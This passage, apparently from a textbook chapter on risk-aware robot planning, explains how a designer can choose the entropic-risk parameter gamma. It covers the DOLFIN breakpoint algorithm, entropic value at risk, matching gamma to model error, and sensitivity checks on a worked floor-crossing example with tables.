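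Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 lab members how they would play a five-step game with imaginary money. At each step, a player could take a safe payment, take double the payment and risk dropping to a lower level, or forgo payment for a chance to move up. Ten of the 15 made different choices in the same situation depending on how much they had already won. An exponential utility function never produces that pattern, so no value of $\gamma$ fits the choices of any of those ten people.

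The participants also answered eight standard-gamble questions. Under the utility function fitted to each person's answers, their play fell short of the best achievable expected utility by 22% on average, and by 76% in one case. Under one square-root function used for everyone, the shortfall was only 13%. Part of this improvement may arise simply because a function that flattens out makes large differences in winnings count for less. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that answers about single gambles predict how the same person would want a robot to behave over a long run.

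### Comparing the plans for every value

The designer can compute the best plan for every value of $\gamma$ and compare the results, instead of asking for a single value. Marthe and colleagues do this with the DOLFIN algorithm, for problems of limited duration in which the agent sees the state. The main task is to find the breakpoints, the values of $\gamma$ at which the best plan changes.

DOLFIN works backwards from the last step and stores the distribution of future rewards for each state. At a given $\gamma$, it measures the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. Entropic risk changes gradually with $\gamma$, so a large gap guarantees that the best action stays the same over some interval, which the algorithm can skip. The gap shrinks near a breakpoint, where the best action changes, so the algorithm takes small fixed steps until it finds the change. In problems with randomly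 generated rewards and probabilities, each breakpoint almost always changes only one action, in one state at one step.

The guaranteed interval can be much shorter than the real one. If costs lie between $-1$ and 1 at each step, and the best action leads by at least $g$ per remaining step, the plan can't change within $\gamma g/2$ of the current $\gamma$. On the floor at $\gamma=0.1$, scanning leads the detour by 0.42. After rescaling the costs, the rule guarantees that scanning is best only for $\gamma$ between 0.098 and 0.102, though it is actually best from 0.044 to 0.174. Even so, a plain grid needed up to 15 times as many evaluations as DOLFIN in one test.

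Once the designer has the list of plans, they can evaluate each by any measure, including ones that are hard to optimise directly. Marthe and colleagues tested this on a shop that can hold ten items and decides how many to order in each of ten periods. DOLFIN found 20 policies. The table shows how many times per 100,000 runs profit would be at or below a given share of the best average profit.

| Profit threshold | Risk-neutral policy | Best of the 20 policies | Best possible policy |
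|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the best average | 11.1 | 1.26 | 0.063 |
| 33% | 42.4 | 8.4 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 573 | 326 | 78.5 |

At the lowest threshold, the best of the 20 policies cuts the risk by almost 90%, but the best possible policy cuts it by a further factor of 20. That policy depends on the profit so far, which no policy on the list does. The list can also leave out simpler plans, such as scanning when the scan costs 1.6, because they aren't optimal at any $\gamma$.

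Hidden states make the comparison harder but don't remove the breakpoints. With a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many deterministic plans, and any two with different cost distributions can tie at only finitely many values of $\gamma$. But even a small problem soon has too many plans to compare one by one. An algorithm like DOLFIN would have to compare actions at beliefs instead of states, and the reweighted belief changes with $\gamma$. It is more practical to solve the POMDP for perhaps ten values of $\gamma$ and simulate each plan, drawing the hidden states from the ordinary belief, though this may miss a plan that is best only in a narrow range of $\gamma$.

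### Letting a confidence level set the value

The entropic value at risk (EVaR) replaces $\gamma$ with a probability $\alpha$. In terms of costs, the formula in *Risk-Aware Robotics* is

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C)=\inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\rho_\gamma(C)+\frac1\gamma\ln\frac1\alpha\Big\}$$

EVaR comes from Chernoff's bound. For each $\gamma$, the expression in braces is a level that the total cost reaches or exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$, and EVaR is the lowest of these levels. A small $\gamma$ makes the second term large, while a large $\gamma$ pushes the first term towards the worst possible cost, so the best $\gamma$ often lies in between.

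To plan with EVaR, the designer finds the lowest entropic risk at each $\gamma$, adds the second term and picks the $\gamma$ with the lowest sum. In the floor example with $\alpha=0.97$, the sum is 3.67 at $\gamma=0.02$, where crossing is best, 2.88 at $\gamma=0.1$, where scanning is best, and 3.15 at $\gamma=0.2$, where the detour is best. It approaches 3 as $\gamma$ increases further. The robot scans because 2.88 is the lowest of these sums.

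Su and colleagues prefer EVaR to entropic risk because $\gamma$ is hard to interpret and depends on the scale of the costs. Doubling every cost doubles EVaR and halves the $\gamma$ given by the formula, so the plan stays the same. However, $\alpha$ is less intuitive than it seems. The table compares three measures at $\alpha=0.05$.

| Plan | Value at risk | CVaR | EVaR | $\gamma$ selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
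| Cross | 1 | 20 | 20 | Unlimited |
| Scan, then follow the report | 4 | 5.70 | 15.10 | 0.325 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 3 | Unlimited |

EVaR is never below the other two, and it is far above them for scanning. The robot crosses if $\alpha$ is above about 0.988, scans if $\alpha$ is between 0.958 and 0.988, and takes the detour at any lower value, including conventional levels such as 0.05 and 0.10.

The reason is clearer from the adversarial form of EVaR, which *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2020) describes as a worst-case average over a set of distributions. The adversary may choose any distribution whose divergence from the model is at most $\ln(1/\alpha)$. At $\alpha=0.5$, the adversary can raise the chance of a weak floor from 5% to 45%, whereas the CVaR adversary can only double it to 10%. Crossing therefore has an EVaR of 9.58 and a CVaR of 2.90.

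If the designer's goal is CVaR, it is better to choose directly from DOLFIN's list of plans. In the shop example, the best policy on that list had an average profit of 32.54 in the worst 5% of runs, compared with 32.28 for the policy that optimised EVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ and 31.45 for the risk-neutral policy. *RASR* (2022) lists EVaR, like CVaR, among the measures that are not dynamically consistent. The agent should therefore keep the selected $\gamma$ throughout, because recalculating EVaR after each observation could make it abandon its plan.

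### Matching the value to errors in the model

Since $1/\gamma$ is the price of distorting the model, the designer can choose $\gamma$ so that the distortion matches the error they think plausible. When the robot crosses, the adversary multiplies the odds of a weak floor by $e^{19\gamma}$, because a weak floor costs 19 more than a sound one. If the model says $p$ but the true probability could be as high as $q$, the matching value is

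$$\gamma=\frac1{19}\ln\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}$$

Suppose the 5% figure comes from engineers inspecting 40 floors and finding two weak ones. The 95% upper confidence limit is then about 15%, which gives $\gamma=0.064$, and the robot scans. If they had found 20 weak floors among 400, the limit would be about 7% and $\gamma$ about 0.02, so the robot would cross. With more data, the designer can therefore be less cautious, as long as model error is the only concern.

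If only one probability is doubtful, it is simpler to change it and keep the planner risk-neutral. If 15% of floors are weak, the expected cost is 3.85 for crossing, 2.73 for scanning and 3 for the detour, so the robot again scans. Letting the adversary distort probabilities at a penalty is more useful when many probabilities are doubtful and nobody can list all the ways they might be wrong. But the adversary also distorts probabilities that the engineers know well, so a robot with a fixed $\gamma$ stays cautious about ordinary bad luck even after millions of inspections. Benyamine and colleagues avoid this by applying the risk measure only to uncertainty about the model.

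A risk-averse utility also treats an error that persists for the whole run differently from one that is new at every step. Suppose the robot crosses ten floors in the same building, and the share of weak floors is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is still 5%, but the chance of three or more collapses is 2.7%, compared with 1.2% if each floor is independently weak with probability 5%. In a POMDP, the designer can represent a persistent error by making the building's quality part of the hidden state, which also lets the robot learn about the building from each floor it crosses. At $\gamma=0.1$, modeling the error this way raises the certainty equivalent of crossing all ten floors from 35.0 to 44.7, although the expected cost stays at 19.5.

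### Checking the choice on the floor

Whatever the source of $\gamma$, the designer can check it in four steps:

1. List the candidate plans and the range of $\gamma$ in which each is best.
2. For each plan, report the expected cost, the chance of failure and the severity of bad outcomes, using the model's ordinary probabilities.
3. Choose a plan from these figures, and see whether the proposed $\gamma$ leads to it.
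4. Change the doubtful numbers in the model and repeat the comparison.

The first two steps give this table for the floor.

| Range of $\gamma$ | Plan | Expected cost | Chance of breaking through | Average over the worst 5% of runs | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.044 | Cross | 1.95 | 5% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.044 to 0.174 | Scan, then follow the report | 2.375 | 0.5% | 5.70 | 21 |
| Above 0.174 | Detour | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

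An operator can choose from this table without knowing what $\gamma$ is. If preventing a collapse is worth between about 9.4 and 125 on top of the cost of 20 already in the model, scanning is the right choice and $\gamma=0.1$ is a suitable setting. This is the same range as for the penalties described earlier. In a larger problem, the figures would come from simulation, and measuring a 0.5% risk to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 19,000 runs.

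The fourth step is harder to pass. The next table shows the values of $\gamma$ for which scanning is best if the cost of breaking through is half or twice the original estimate and the share of weak floors is 2%, 5% or 10%.

| Share of weak floors | Breaking through costs 10 | Costs 20 | Costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.427 to 0.632 | 0.124 to 0.244 | 0.028 to 0.093 |
| 5% | 0.266 to 0.487 | 0.044 to 0.174 | 0 to 0.058 |
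| 10% | 0.133 to 0.359 | 0 to 0.111 | 0 to 0.024 |

With $\gamma=0.1$, the robot scans in only two of the nine cases, crosses in four, and takes the detour in three. Even the best value, around 0.05, leads to scanning in only four cases.

The scanning plan is much less sensitive to the two estimates than the setting that produced it. Across the nine cases, its expected cost ranges from 2.25 to 2.75, and the robot's chance of breaking through ranges from 0.2% to 1%. The expected cost of crossing ranges from 1.18 to 4.90. Always scanning is never more than 1.07 above the plan with the lowest expected cost, whereas the gap can reach 1.82 for always taking the detour and 2.15 for always crossing. If the designer can't narrow down the two estimates, this is a good reason to approve the scanning plan directly and to repeat the check before letting a planner replace it.
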